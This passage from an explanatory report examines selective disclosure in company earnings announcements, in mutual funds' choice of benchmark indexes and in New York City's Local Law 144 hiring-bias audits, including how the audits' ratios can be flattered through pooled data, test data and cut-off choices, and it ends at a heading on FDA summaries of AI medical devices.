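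Schrand and Walther (2000), in *Strategic Benchmarks in Earnings Announcements*, found that managers announcing quarterly earnings were more likely to mention last year's one-off item separately if it was a gain on property or equipment than if it was a loss. This tendency was stronger when it helped the company avoid a disappointing comparison.

There was some evidence that investors relied on whichever comparison the company gave them. *Investors' Evaluations of Strategic Prior-Period Benchmark Disclosures in Earnings Announcements* suggests that this was because they had limited memory of last year's gain or loss, rather than because they deliberately ignored it. In its experiment, a clear description of that gain or loss changed how investors used last year's earnings.

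Schrand and Walther found no evidence that managers exploited the resulting mispricing of the shares before the full financial statements came out. The selection looks deliberate, but it isn't clear how much managers gained from it beyond a better first impression.

### Funds that choose their own yardstick

A mutual fund pools investors' money to buy shares or other assets. The SEC requires each fund to compare its past returns with at least one "appropriate" broad market index, which tracks the returns on a large group of investments. The fund picks the index, and even similar indexes can have different returns. In *How funds change benchmarks to flatter their performance*, Swedroe (2022) compares two indexes of smaller US companies. From 1994 to 2021, the Russell 2000 returned 9.5% a year and the S&P SmallCap 600 returned 11.1%. A fund that made 10.5% a year would have beaten the Russell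 2000 but not the S&P SmallCap 600.

*Performance evaluation and self-designated benchmark indexes in the mutual fund industry* (Sensoy, 2009) examined actively managed US share funds, whose managers pick investments instead of copying an index. Almost a third named an index that didn't match the fund's style, meaning the size of the companies it bought and whether it preferred cheap shares or fast-growing firms. Investors still put more money into funds that beat their named index, even after Sensoy accounted for performance against better-matched measures. Sensoy considers the evidence consistent with funds choosing these indexes to attract money.

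A fund might keep a mismatched index innocently, out of habit or because its investors know it, and that index might be harder to beat than a well-matched one. Cremers, Fulkerson and Riley, whose work Swedroe summarises, therefore checked whether the mismatched indexes were easier or harder to beat. They compared the holdings of 1,745 funds between 1991 and 2015 with those in various indexes to find the closest match for each fund. In roughly a quarter of cases, the fund's chosen index differed substantially from the closest match. On average, these funds beat their chosen index by 0.17 percentage points a year but trailed the better match by 1.26 points. The better-matched indexes were usually riskier, which explained most of the difference in returns.

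When a fund's chosen index overstated its performance by one percentage point, the fund attracted about as much money as if it had actually raised its return by 0.54 points. Investors therefore seem to have discounted the overstatement, but by slightly less than half.

The strongest evidence comes from funds that change their index. A fund may replace its index and compare its past returns with those of the new one, even though it chose that index after earning them. It must show the old index for only one more year. A fund that trailed its old index for a decade can therefore switch to one it would have beaten and, after a year, drop the unfavourable comparison from its prospectus, the document that describes the fund to investors.

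For *Moving the Goalposts?*, Mullally and Rossi (2025) collected funds' chosen indexes by hand from their prospectuses and found that funds tended to add indexes with lower past returns and drop those with higher ones. *How Mutual Funds Change Benchmarks to Manipulate Performance*, their post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, gives figures from a working version of the study. Of 2,870 funds, 1,050 changed their index at least once between 2006 and 2018. The new indexes had returned 0.83% less than the funds' existing ones over one year, 2.39% less over five years and 4.81% less over ten. The gap was larger against the indexes that best matched the funds' strategies.

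Funds have legitimate reasons to change an index. A fund that starts buying smaller companies, for example, needs an index of smaller companies. Vanguard, a large fund company, said in a statement carried by the trade magazine Investment Advisor (2022) that it chooses indexes by considering how they are built and which part of the market they cover. But if funds changed indexes only for such reasons, the new indexes would probably have had higher past returns than the old ones about as often as lower returns. The changes were also more common among funds with high fees, poor performance and departing investors, and among funds sold through brokers, whose customers tend to know less about investing.

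Over the five years after the change, funds that changed their index attracted $70 million more from investors than funds that didn't, even though they continued to perform worse than their peers. The new index seems to have brought in some of this money, but it is hard to tell how much, because a struggling fund might have increased its marketing at the same time.

Other research is more favourable to the industry. Alpha Architect's *Self-Declared Benchmarks and Fund Manager Intent* summarises a 2024 working paper by Chen, Evans and Sun, who studied 3,706 funds. The share of money held in funds with mismatched indexes fell from 45% in 2008 to about 27% in 2020, mainly because specialised funds switched to indexes that suited them better. Among funds with broad strategies, a mismatched index didn't make performance look better than it was. Chen and colleagues attribute the improvement to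 market pressures, including investors who learned to look more carefully.

These findings are consistent with those of Mullally and Rossi, because a fund may correct a real mismatch and still choose the moment, or the particular index, that makes its record look best. But Chen and colleagues' results show that any single change of index is weak evidence of manipulation. The evidence of manipulation comes from the pattern across many funds.

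### Why researchers could detect the selection

All these studies rely on public records that contain what the company or fund left out. Kolev and colleagues could calculate exclusions by subtraction. If a company reports official earnings of 20 cents per share and adjusted earnings of 25 cents, it has excluded 5 cents of costs. If its accounts show 3 cents of special items, the other 2 cents are other kinds of costs. Researchers can then check the following year's accounts to see whether similar costs recur. Mullally and Rossi could look up the past returns of the index that a fund dropped, the index it added, and others it might have chosen.

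Researchers can therefore show an unfavourable pattern, but not intent. Neither the fund studies nor the work on exclusions relies on internal messages in which someone admits to picking a flattering figure, so the researchers use phrases like "consistent with".

### How far the lessons carry over to AI

The studies of accounts and funds show that firms report selectively even when outsiders can detect it. AI firms, whose results are usually private, may do so more because they are less likely to be caught. But readers who know that they can't check a summary might also trust it less, which would reduce the benefit of making it flattering. The finance studies can't show whether AI firms are more selective, because almost everything they examine has a public record behind it. They also don't justify assuming that a measure chosen by an AI firm is misleading. Adjusted earnings are often informative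 because managers know their business, and an AI developer may likewise know that a standard test suits its system badly.

The methods are harder to apply to AI evaluations. The employer in the earlier hiring example used a standard measure, but outsiders couldn't calculate the ratio it left out because the applicants' records were private. Many AI evaluations don't even have an agreed measure. Accountants can say exactly what a company excluded from its profit because GAAP defines the full figure. No such rule defines a complete evaluation of a chatbot, so there is often no complete result to compare with what a firm reports.

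Omitted AI results are also harder to check against what happens later. A cost that a company wrongly called one-off will eventually turn up in its accounts. If a vendor leaves a poor test result for its scan-reading software out of a summary, the errors may turn up in hospitals, but nobody is required to collect and publish them beside the original claim.

The methods work best when the test is public and anyone can use the model. If a developer compares its new model with a weak rival, a reader can look up the score of a stronger one, much as an investor can look up another index. If a developer stops reporting a test that it used for its previous model, a researcher can run the test and see whether the new model does badly. The researcher's score may differ from the one the developer left out if they used different prompts or tools. Outsiders can't make these checks for tests that the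 developer keeps secret or versions of the model that it never releases.

A reconciliation rule like Regulation G could still help in some cases if lawmakers first chose an official figure. A developer that publishes its best score from 20 runs could be required to give the average of all 20 beside it, which would take little work because it already has the scores. But the rule would have to let the developer leave out runs that failed for technical reasons, such as a server crash. Companies under SEC scrutiny apparently moved ordinary costs into special items, and a developer could similarly classify low-scoring runs as failed ones, which readers could not detect without the records of the runs.

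## Who publishes hiring audits in New York City

When a New York City employer's website has no hiring audit, researchers often can't tell whether the employer should have posted one, because Local Law 144, the city's hiring-audit law, covers a tool only if the employer gives its output enough weight. Researchers who study company accounts, by contrast, know which companies had to publish them.

### What Local Law 144 requires

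The City Council passed the law in late 2021, and DCWP began enforcing it on July 5, 2023. It applies to employers and employment agencies that use automated tools to choose among applicants or staff seeking promotion. The vendors that build most of these tools have no duties under it.

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires that an independent auditor has examined a tool within the past year before an employer may use it. The auditor can't have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and can't work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. The audit must give impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The employer must then post a summary with these figures, the source of the data and the date it began using the tool, and keep the summary up for at least six months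 after it last uses the tool.

The employer must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before it uses the tool. It can give this notice on its website, in the job posting, or by mail or email. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one. Applicants can write to ask what data the tool collects and where the data comes from. The law firm Fisher Phillips notes that the employer has 30 days to answer unless it already publishes this information.

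Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. One of the hypothetical audits in DCWP's rule covers a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", and the impact ratio for Asian women is 0.33. The employer in that example could publish the figure and keep using the tool without violating Local Law 144, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

According to DLA Piper's *New York City set to enforce AI law*, penalties run from $375 for a first violation to $1,500 for the third and later ones. A missing audit, a missing notice and each day of unlawful use all count as separate violations.

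### A definition that depends on the employer

Under DCWP's rule, the law covers a tool if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached another way. The output can be a score, ranking, label or recommendation.

Suppose two employers buy the same software, which scores every applicant. The first employer bases 40% of its decision on the score, 30% on the CV and 30% on an interview. The score has the largest weight, so this employer needs an audit. The second bases half of its decision on the score and half on an interview. It relies on the software more heavily than the first, but the score doesn't outweigh the interview, so this employer needs no audit unless it also uses the score to overrule its staff.

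Most recruiters probably don't attach exact percentages to their criteria, which leaves the employer a lot of room for judgment. Applicants have no formal way to challenge that judgment.

Civil society groups had warned DCWP about this problem. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) analysed the 46 public comments on the last draft of the rule and found that these groups frequently asked DCWP to remove the "substantially assist" test, because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry commenters wanted to keep the test, and DCWP kept it. People with knowledge of the drafting told Groves and colleagues that AI vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition.

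### A search of 391 employers

For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students look for audits and notices as a job seeker would. In October and November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 a notice, including 11 that had posted both. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

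These numbers don't give a posting rate for the whole city. Most of the employers were on the list because they had hired Cornell graduates, so professional jobs are overrepresented. Wright and colleagues also added employers whose audits they had found in a pilot study, which probably raised the share that had posted one. But the students missed some documents. The researchers learned of two audits only after emailing employers.

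Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for the other 373 employers. It means that a disclosure is missing, but outsiders can't call this a violation because they don't know whether the law covers the employer's tool. They list seven possible reasons for a missing document. The right-hand column below shows how DCWP's rule applies to each.

| Possible reason for the missing document | Does the employer break the law? |
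|---|---|
| It uses no automated hiring tool | No |
| It uses a covered tool but doesn't know about the law | Yes |
| It has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking or waiting for an auditor | Yes, if it uses the tool in the meantime |
| It has an audit but keeps it private to limit its legal risk | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It sends notices by mail or email (explains only a missing notice) | No |
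| It posted the document somewhere hard to find | Perhaps, since the posting must be "clear and conspicuous" |

Researchers can therefore count the employers that have posted audits, but not those that have broken the law. They also can't calculate a compliance rate, because nobody knows how many employers the law covers. Job seekers are much like the buyers in Dye's model, who can't tell whether a silent firm had poor results or never tested its software.

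### How auditors and their clients interpreted the law

Between July 2023 and January 2024, Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 people who worked on these audits or had expert knowledge of them. Several complained that the law's scope was too open to interpretation. One said the first hurdle with many clients was whether an audit was a good use of money.

The interviewees disagreed about what an auditor should do. Some prepared clients for an audit, some carried it out, some advised on how to fix the problems found, and some certified that another firm had done the audit properly. A few thought auditors who gave advice could not be independent, while others saw no conflict. Some employers had asked another of their own departments to do the audit because they considered it independent. This seems to conflict with DCWP's ban on auditors who have an employment relationship with the employer.

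Getting data was a common difficulty, and it could make an audit hard to get even for an employer that wanted one. The employer has the legal duty, but the vendor often holds the records and may worry about releasing sensitive data or revealing how its product works. One auditor described getting vendors to cooperate as one of the biggest obstacles to compliance.

The auditors also had considerable freedom to choose which data to use. The auditor who complained about vendors said DCWP gave so little guidance on sampling that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", though this auditor would not do so. The same auditor described clients who reacted to a bad result by insisting they must have sent the wrong data. They may have been right, but a client that can send new data after a bad result gets a second attempt, and DCWP's rule doesn't require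 the summary to mention the first.

### Audits that employers paid for but did not post

The most direct evidence that employers withhold audits comes from the auditors. Wright and colleagues report that several auditors interviewed for the companion study by Groves and colleagues had clients who paid for an audit of a covered system and then declined to post it.

Because the auditors had done the work themselves, their accounts are strong evidence that some employers withheld audits, but they don't show how many did. The auditors are anonymous, and Wright and colleagues don't give the number of clients or the results of the unposted audits. Some of those results may have been good but gone unposted because the client's lawyers preferred to publish nothing.

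The result is known for one audit that an employer posted and then took down before the students began their search, because other researchers had saved a copy. It showed impact ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas. Wright and colleagues asked the employer about it and got no reply. They suggest that the employer may have stopped using such tools in the city.

An employer that stops using a tool must leave the summary up for another six months, and DCWP had been enforcing the law for less than four months when the students started. The removal would have been lawful if the employer had stopped using the tool well before then, or if the law had never covered the tool. Even if the removal was unlawful, one case can't establish that the missing audits tend to be the bad ones.

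### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local government, published a review of DCWP's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller found the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP relied mainly on complaints, but when state auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, 75% never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a post for DCI, a consultancy that sells bias audits.

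DCWP had also reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state auditors reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. One company may account for several of the 17.

The 32 companies came from lists that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of employers with published audits. The comparison is therefore good evidence that DCWP overlooked faults in posted audits, but it does not cover employers that had posted nothing.

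The Comptroller also found that DCWP could look for violations without waiting for a complaint but rarely did. Wright and colleagues had written in 2024 that the law did not give DCWP this power.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to handle complaints better, consult the city's technology office, and use interviews and demonstrations of hiring tools in its investigations. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate all 17 potential violations.

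The lack of evidence of non-compliance is not very reassuring. If most complaints are misrouted, as most of the test calls were, DCWP would see little evidence even if non-compliance were common.

Enforcement may have become tougher in 2026 under a new DCWP commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. DCWP also has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, according to *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) by the law firm WilmerHale. The firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. DCWP's extra staff would probably be most useful asking employers how much weight they give each tool, because that determines whether the law applies.

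### Why so few employers post audits

Of the 26 employers that answered the email from Wright and colleagues, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them. One of the others said that it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in the city. Many of the 23 may well be right, since the law's definition of a covered tool is narrow, but the researchers had no way to check. Some employers seem to have misunderstood the law. The students found statements from companies that they did not rely solely on automated tools. That isn't enough for an exemption, because the law also covers a tool whose output counts more than any other factor.

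The emails could not show how many employers were unaware of the law, because anyone who replied had just read about it. Ignorance may explain some missing audits in the first few months, but it becomes a less plausible explanation the longer the law has been in force.

Weak enforcement, by contrast, gave employers more reason to ignore the law as time passed. In autumn 2023 employers could only guess how strictly DCWP would enforce it. By 2025 an employer that had ignored the law for two years without hearing from DCWP had good reason to think it could continue.

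Fear of lawsuits could explain why an employer would pay for an audit and then hide it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job discrimination law, would usually learn about a disparity in hiring only after someone complained. A posted audit gives the EEOC and private lawyers the numbers without a complaint. Wright and colleagues think lawyers may advise employers that breaking the city's law is less risky than publishing such evidence.

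This advice makes sense mainly because enforcement is weak. At $1,500 a day, a year of violations could cost $547,500, more than the $365,000 a company paid in an EEOC settlement, cited by Wright and colleagues, over hiring software that rejected older applicants. Other lawsuits could cost far more, but an employer that expected to pay the full city penalty would have much less reason to hide its audit. The federal risk also depends on how actively the EEOC pursues such cases, which may have changed since Wright and colleagues wrote in 2024.

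Fear of a lawsuit may also influence whether an employer decides the law applies. An employer with a poor audit could start giving interviews as much weight as the software's score, which may take the tool outside the law. This is legal if the employer really changes how it hires. An employer with a good audit has less reason to do this, so the audits that remain public could look better than average even if every employer obeyed the law.

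Nearly all the impact ratios in the posted audits were above 0.8. Wright and colleagues doubt this means that most of the tools in use treat groups fairly equally. Auditors interviewed for the companion study said that many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, fall below 0.8.

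## What the published hiring audits measure and leave out

Wright and colleagues found nearly all impact ratios above 0.8, but they had only 13 different audit reports. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched for more than a year and collected 44 reports that 31 employers and software vendors had posted between July 2023 and early November 2024. A report may cover several tools, or one tool in several jobs, and the researchers counted each combination of tool and job as a separate audit. Of the resulting 116 audits, 53% contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8.

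### Counting ratios and counting audits

The two findings look contradictory, but the studies counted different things. The contradiction looks sharper because Gerchick and colleagues summarise the earlier finding as 96% of 386 impact ratios exceeding 0.8. The true share seems to be nearer 98%, since Wright and colleagues count only nine ratios below 0.8 and apply the 96% to reports.

| What the researchers counted | How many were below 0.8 |
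|---|---|
| Single impact ratios (Wright and colleagues) | 9 of 386 |
| Sets of ratios, such as all those by race for one tool (Gerchick and colleagues) | 23% had at least one |
| Whole audits (Gerchick and colleagues) | 53% had at least one |

DCWP's rule includes two example audits, each with 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity, and 14 for the two combined. If 4% of all ratios were low and they fell at random, an audit with 23 ratios would have a 61% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.96^23). At the rate of nine in 386, the chance would be 42%. The observed 53% lies between the two. The match is rough because low ratios probably cluster in certain audits and the two samples come from different periods, but half of all audits can include a low ratio even when nearly every ratio is above 0.8.

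Enough published audits contain ratios below 0.8 to suggest that employers do not hide every bad result. Auditors had described many tools on the market, perhaps most, as falling below 0.8, which was one reason to think the published audits were unusually good. The low ratios in those audits weaken that reason. The published audits look much like the market described if the auditors meant that these tools had at least one low ratio, but they may still be better than average if the auditors meant something more serious, such as a low ratio for all women or for a large racial group.

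Employers may also hide only the most damaging audits. All the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found involved race, either alone or combined with sex, and none came from comparing only men and women. In 41% of the sets with a low ratio, a group of non-White applicants had a rate less than four-fifths that of a White group, and the rest showed no clear pattern. An employer might well publish a low ratio for a few dozen people, which it can attribute to chance, but withhold one for all its female applicants. Alternatively, the tools may treat men and women much alike. Some employers withhold audits, as their auditors reported, but many others have published results that could embarrass them.

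### Small groups and the comparison group

Chance can easily produce a low ratio in a small group. In the first of DCWP's sample audits, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, or 41.2%. White men have the highest rate, 52.2%, so these women's impact ratio is 0.79. If the tool selected one more of them, the ratio would be 0.90.

These 17 women make up less than 1% of the applicants in the sample. Because an auditor may leave out the ratio of any group below 2%, the auditor could omit their ratio of 0.79, and every remaining ratio would be above 0.8. The auditor would have to justify the exclusion, and the summary would still have to show the group's number of applicants and selection rate, so a reader could work out the missing ratio.

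There is a reasonable case for leaving out ratios that mean little, but a group's percentage of the pool is a strange way to identify them. In the second sample audit, four of the 168 people are Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men. They make up 2.4% of the pool, so the auditor must report their ratio, even though a different result for one man would change the group's selection rate by 25 percentage points. But in a pool of 10,000, an auditor may exclude a group of 190, which is enough people to estimate a 50% selection rate to within about 7 points.

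The rule also repeatedly removes the same groups. Wright and colleagues found that the reports omitted 20% of impact ratios on these grounds, mostly those of Indigenous groups. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2024), who work for Eticas, a company that sells such audits, compare the threshold with census figures. American Indian and Alaska Native women make up 0.11% of New York City's population, and Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander women 0.02%. The shares for men in these two groups are the same. Women of two or more races make up 1.83% and men 1.57%. An employer whose applicants matched the city's population would not have to publish a ratio for any of these six groups, however many people applied.

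At least one report left out more than the 2% rule allows. An audit of Lendlease by the firm Holistic AI gave no impact ratios by race or ethnicity, according to Wright and colleagues.

Auditors also chose different groups to compare the others with. Under DCWP's definition, the comparison is always the most selected group, so no ratio can exceed 1. Yet Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio above 1 in 54% of audits. Most of these were DCI's audits of HireVue's tools, in which DCI's method of combining data sometimes made a less selected group the comparison. In another audit, the auditor seems to have used the most selected group among those that made up more than 2% of the data.

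The choice of comparison group can change the ratios a lot. Suppose a tool selects 70% of a very small group, 50% of White applicants and 42% of Black applicants. The ratio for Black applicants is 0.42/0.70 = 0.60 if the small group is the comparison and 0.42/0.50 = 0.84 if White applicants are. Using a comparison group with a lower selection rate always raises the other groups' ratios. The auditor may have a good reason not to use the small group, since a tiny group's rate is unreliable, but a reader who sees only the 0.84 will not know that another reading of the rule gives 0.60.

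### Data from other employers and from random numbers

Three quarters of the 44 reports used historical data, meaning records of real applicants whom the tool had assessed. Another 16% used test data, meaning any other data. Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the type in the remaining 9%.

DCWP's rule allows an auditor to pool historical data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer may rely on the resulting audit if it gave the auditor its own data or has never used the tool. The rule sets no minimum for how much of the data must be the employer's own.

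In an invented example, one employer selects far fewer women than men, and a larger one selects them equally.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| First employer | 50 of 100 (50%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 0.60 |
| Second employer | 200 of 400 (50%) | 200 of 400 (50%) | 1.00 |
| Both together | 250 of 500 (50%) | 230 of 500 (46%) | 0.92 |

The first employer can post the 0.92 on its website although its own ratio is 0.60. The second employer supplied four fifths of the records and treated men and women equally, so its records hide most of the first employer's disparity.

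Pooling employers' data can also make them look worse than they are. Suppose one company has 400 male and 100 female applicants and selects half of each group, while another has 100 male and 400 female applicants and selects a tenth of each. Both companies select men and women at equal rates, so each has a ratio of 1.00. Together they select 210 of 500 men and 90 of 500 women, a ratio of 0.43, only because most of the women applied to the more selective company.

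Employers have ordinary reasons to pool data. A small company may have too few applicants for a meaningful audit, and one that has just bought a tool has no records. But readers often can't tell when employers have pooled data or how much it matters. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in reports that different employers had posted, and called them silent duplicates. Reports on HireVue's tools from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably included results from the same underlying analyses. DCI had conducted every audit in which the researchers found duplicates. The rule permits shared audits, so the duplicates don't show wrongdoing, but an applicant who compares JetBlue's figures with Pfizer's may count the same evidence twice.

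Employers with too few records can use test data, which may resemble their own hiring even less. The summary must explain why the auditor used test data and describe where it came from. Some auditors invented applicants and scored them with a Python function that picks any number in a range with equal probability. If every group's scores come from the same random generator, about half of each group will score above the median, so all the ratios will be close to 1 however the tool treats real people. Another set of test data produced exactly equal selection rates for every group. Gerchick and colleagues doubt that such results are at all related to the tools' effects in practice.

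Even real records may come from outside New York City, and the law does not require local data. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino thought the data in some published audits came from elsewhere, based on the population breakdowns.

### The median and other cut-offs

For a tool that selects or rejects people, the auditor compares the groups' selection rates. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants, calculates what share of each group scored above it, and divides each share by the highest share.

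Few employers will set their cut-off exactly at the median, and the choice of cut-off can change the ratio greatly. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply, and 520 from the first group and 480 from the second score above the median. The published ratio is then 0.48/0.52 = 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top tenth, made up of 130 people from the first group and 70 from the second, the ratio of interview rates is 0.07/0.13 = 0.54.

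A small difference between groups usually grows towards the top of the scale. If the scores in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a ratio of 0.92 at the median would become about 0.84 in the top tenth. In the example it drops to 0.54 because the first group's scores are also about a fifth more spread out. An auditor who looks only at the median can't detect that difference in spread.

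A low cut-off has the opposite effect. If the two groups are the same size, the employer rejects only the bottom tenth of all applicants, and all 200 rejected applicants come from the second group, 80% of that group still passes, compared with 100% of the first. The ratio is 0.80, the lowest possible at this cut-off.

Gerchick and colleagues call the median an unrealistic cut-off because employers set their own. They are right, but they do not discuss how a fixed cut-off stops an employer from picking whichever one gives the best ratio. Requiring the ratio at the cut-off the employer actually uses would be more informative, but harder to apply when several employers with different cut-offs share one audit.

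For a few tools, being selected is bad for the applicant. HackerRank, which runs programming tests for recruiters, commissioned audits of its plagiarism detector, which flags applicants who may have cheated. If such a tool flags 10% of one group and 5% of another, the formula gives the second group an impact ratio of 0.50, although that group is better off. Using the shares not flagged, 90% and 95%, would instead give the first group a ratio of 0.95. Gerchick and colleagues left HackerRank's tools out of their analysis of impact ratios for this reason.

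An impact ratio also covers only one step in hiring. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino point out that it may show who received a high ranking but not who was offered a job, and that recruiters' decisions before and after the software runs can change the outcome. An equal ratio also doesn't show that the tool judges qualifications accurately, since a tool that picked applicants at random would do very well in a New York audit.

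### Applicants of unknown race or sex

In 83% of the audits, the auditor lacked the race or sex of some applicants. In several reports, applicants whose race or sex was unknown far outnumbered the rest. One innocent reason is that applicants can decline to answer. The summary must state how many people the auditor left out, but it doesn't have to show how they fared.

Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much the missing applicants could matter. For each group, they assumed that all the unidentified applicants belonged to it, and calculated its selection rate in the two most extreme cases:

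lowest rate = known selected / (known applicants + unidentified applicants)

highest rate = (known selected + unidentified applicants) / (known applicants + unidentified applicants)

The researchers calculated the lowest rate as if the tool had rejected all the unidentified applicants, and the highest as if it had selected them all. They then divided both rates by the most selected group's rate, which they left unchanged.

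Suppose a tool selects 250 of 500 applicants in group A and 90 of 200 in group B, and the group of another 100 applicants is unknown. The published ratio for group B is 0.45/0.50 = 0.90. If all 100 belong to group B and the tool rejected them, group B's rate is 90/300 = 30% and its ratio is 0.60. If they all belong to group B and the tool selected them, group B's rate is 190/300 = 63% and its ratio to group A's rate is 1.27. Group B would then be the most selected group, which would make group A's official ratio 0.79. In both cases, one group's ratio is below 0.8.

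With this method, the published figures can't rule out that 70% of the impact ratios lie below 0.8. The 70% isn't an estimate of how many tools have low ratios, because the assumption behind it is very unlikely to hold for any one group. It also can't hold for all groups in an audit at once, since the same 100 people can't all be Asian and also all be Black.

The researchers also tried a milder assumption, that the unidentified applicants are divided among the groups in the same proportions as the identified ones. In the example, group B makes up 200 of the 700 identified applicants, so about 29 of the 100 unidentified applicants would belong to it. Group B's ratio would be 0.79 if the tool rejected all 29 and 1.04 if it selected them all. Under this assumption, 28% of the published ratios could lie below 0.8. The 28% figure is still a worst case in one respect, because it assumes that the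 tool rejected every unidentified member of the group in question.

Gerchick and colleagues preferred the first assumption, partly because they read earlier research as suggesting that people who withhold their race or sex are unlikely to resemble those who give it. The second figure is still probably the more useful guide to ordinary uncertainty. The choice matters most for very small groups. Under the first assumption, a handful of missing applicants could produce almost any ratio for such a group, but under the second, hardly any of them would be assigned to it.

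### Discrimination hacking

With so many choices of data, an employer or vendor could try several and keep the one with the best ratio. Black, Gillis and Hall (2024), in *D-Hacking*, call this discrimination hacking, which means choosing among models or data until a measure of fairness looks good, although the result may not hold for other people. The name comes from p-hacking, in which a researcher analyses the same data in different ways until something appears statistically significant. Discrimination hacking can also be accidental, since a developer who tests many models in good faith and keeps the one that scores as fairest may have kept one that scored well by chance.

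Black and colleagues trained four common types of model on mortgage data from Boston and tried to reduce the gap between the rates at which each model selected men and women. They did this on ten random splits of the data into training and test sets. Logistic regression was clearly the least fair, with an average gap of about 20 percentage points, roughly twice that of the others. But on one split its gap was only 6.7 points, while the other models had gaps of between 8.4 and 12.8. A developer who showed only that split could present the least fair model as the fairest.

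In a second experiment, the researchers trained and tested models on data from Suffolk County, which includes Boston, and then applied them to a more rural part of the region. The gap for logistic regression rose from 8.7 to 30.6 points. The model with the smallest gap in Suffolk County did not have the smallest gap in the rural area. An employer that relies on an audit of applicants from another region could be misled in the same way.

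An employer in New York can run a similar search without changing the model. Suppose a tool selects 20% of men and 15.6% of women in the long run, a ratio of 0.78, and 1,000 of each apply every year. The ratio will reach 0.8 by chance in about 40% of years. An employer that has four years of records and may submit any one of them has about an 87% chance of finding a year that reaches 0.8. If it had to combine all four years, its chance of reaching 0.8 would be about 30%.

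*Fairness Hacking* (2023) distinguishes two ways of searching for a flattering result. The first is to keep the same measure but add or remove groups, for example by leaving out race. The second is to try different measures until one gives a fair result. Local Law 144 largely prevents the second by prescribing the impact ratio, and restricts the first by listing the groups. It mainly leaves open the choice of data, along with some freedom over small groups and comparisons.

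None of this research shows that a New York employer or vendor has searched for a flattering ratio. Black and colleagues demonstrated the problem with lending data, and proving it in hiring would require the results that the employer did not use. The auditor may not have those results. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino say that the organisations now seeking audits show a strong commitment to compliance, but acknowledge that auditors rely on whatever data these clients provide.

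### "Passed" labels and replaced reports

Most applicants will not study a table of 23 ratios, so the label above it matters. The law sets no passing mark, but some auditors and vendors set their own. The audit firm BABL AI stated whether tools had "passed" various standards, including in audits of the vendor Eightfold's software where demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published BABL AI audit with a "failed" verdict. The tools may all have met the firm's standards, or vendors may have fixed problems before the final report or kept failures private.

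A dashboard for Beamery, another vendor of recruitment software, rated its results green, yellow or red. All were green, meaning "clear", and all came from test data. Another vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version did not appear to give the number of applicants in each group. No audit under Local Law 144 could support such a claim, because the law covers only race and sex, not age or disability.

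Many reports also lacked basic facts. In 86% of audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date the employer began using the tool, which the employer must publish. They could not identify the job in 62% or the auditor in 3.4%. In some tables, the selection rate did not match the number of people selected divided by the number who had applied, and rounding could explain only some of these mismatches. Some dates may be missing because vendors, who have no duties under the law, posted some of the reports themselves, and a tool with many customers has no single starting date. These omissions and errors look more like carelessness than strategy, because few of them would make a tool seem fairer.

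Audits are also hard to compare from one year to the next. The researchers found 2024 counterparts for 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Almost all kept the same auditor and type of data, but some appeared to reuse data from the same period, while others used newer records or mixed old and new. The reports often lacked a version number for the tool, so a better ratio in 2024 could reflect improved software or only a different set of applicants.

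Employers and auditors often replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address. Most companies update web pages this way, and it seems to be lawful, since DCWP's rule requires only the results of the most recent audit. But it destroys the kind of record that allowed finance researchers to catch funds changing their benchmarks. Gerchick and colleagues began saving permanent copies when they noticed the practice, but one report had disappeared from its website before they could check their data against it, so they had to drop it from the study.

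## Public summaries for AI medical devices in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps public summaries of AI medical devices online, including some for devices it cleared in the 1990s, whereas old hiring audits often disappear from New York employers' websites. The FDA also publishes a list of these devices, so researchers know which products to look up and can count what the summaries leave out.

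### How a device reaches the market

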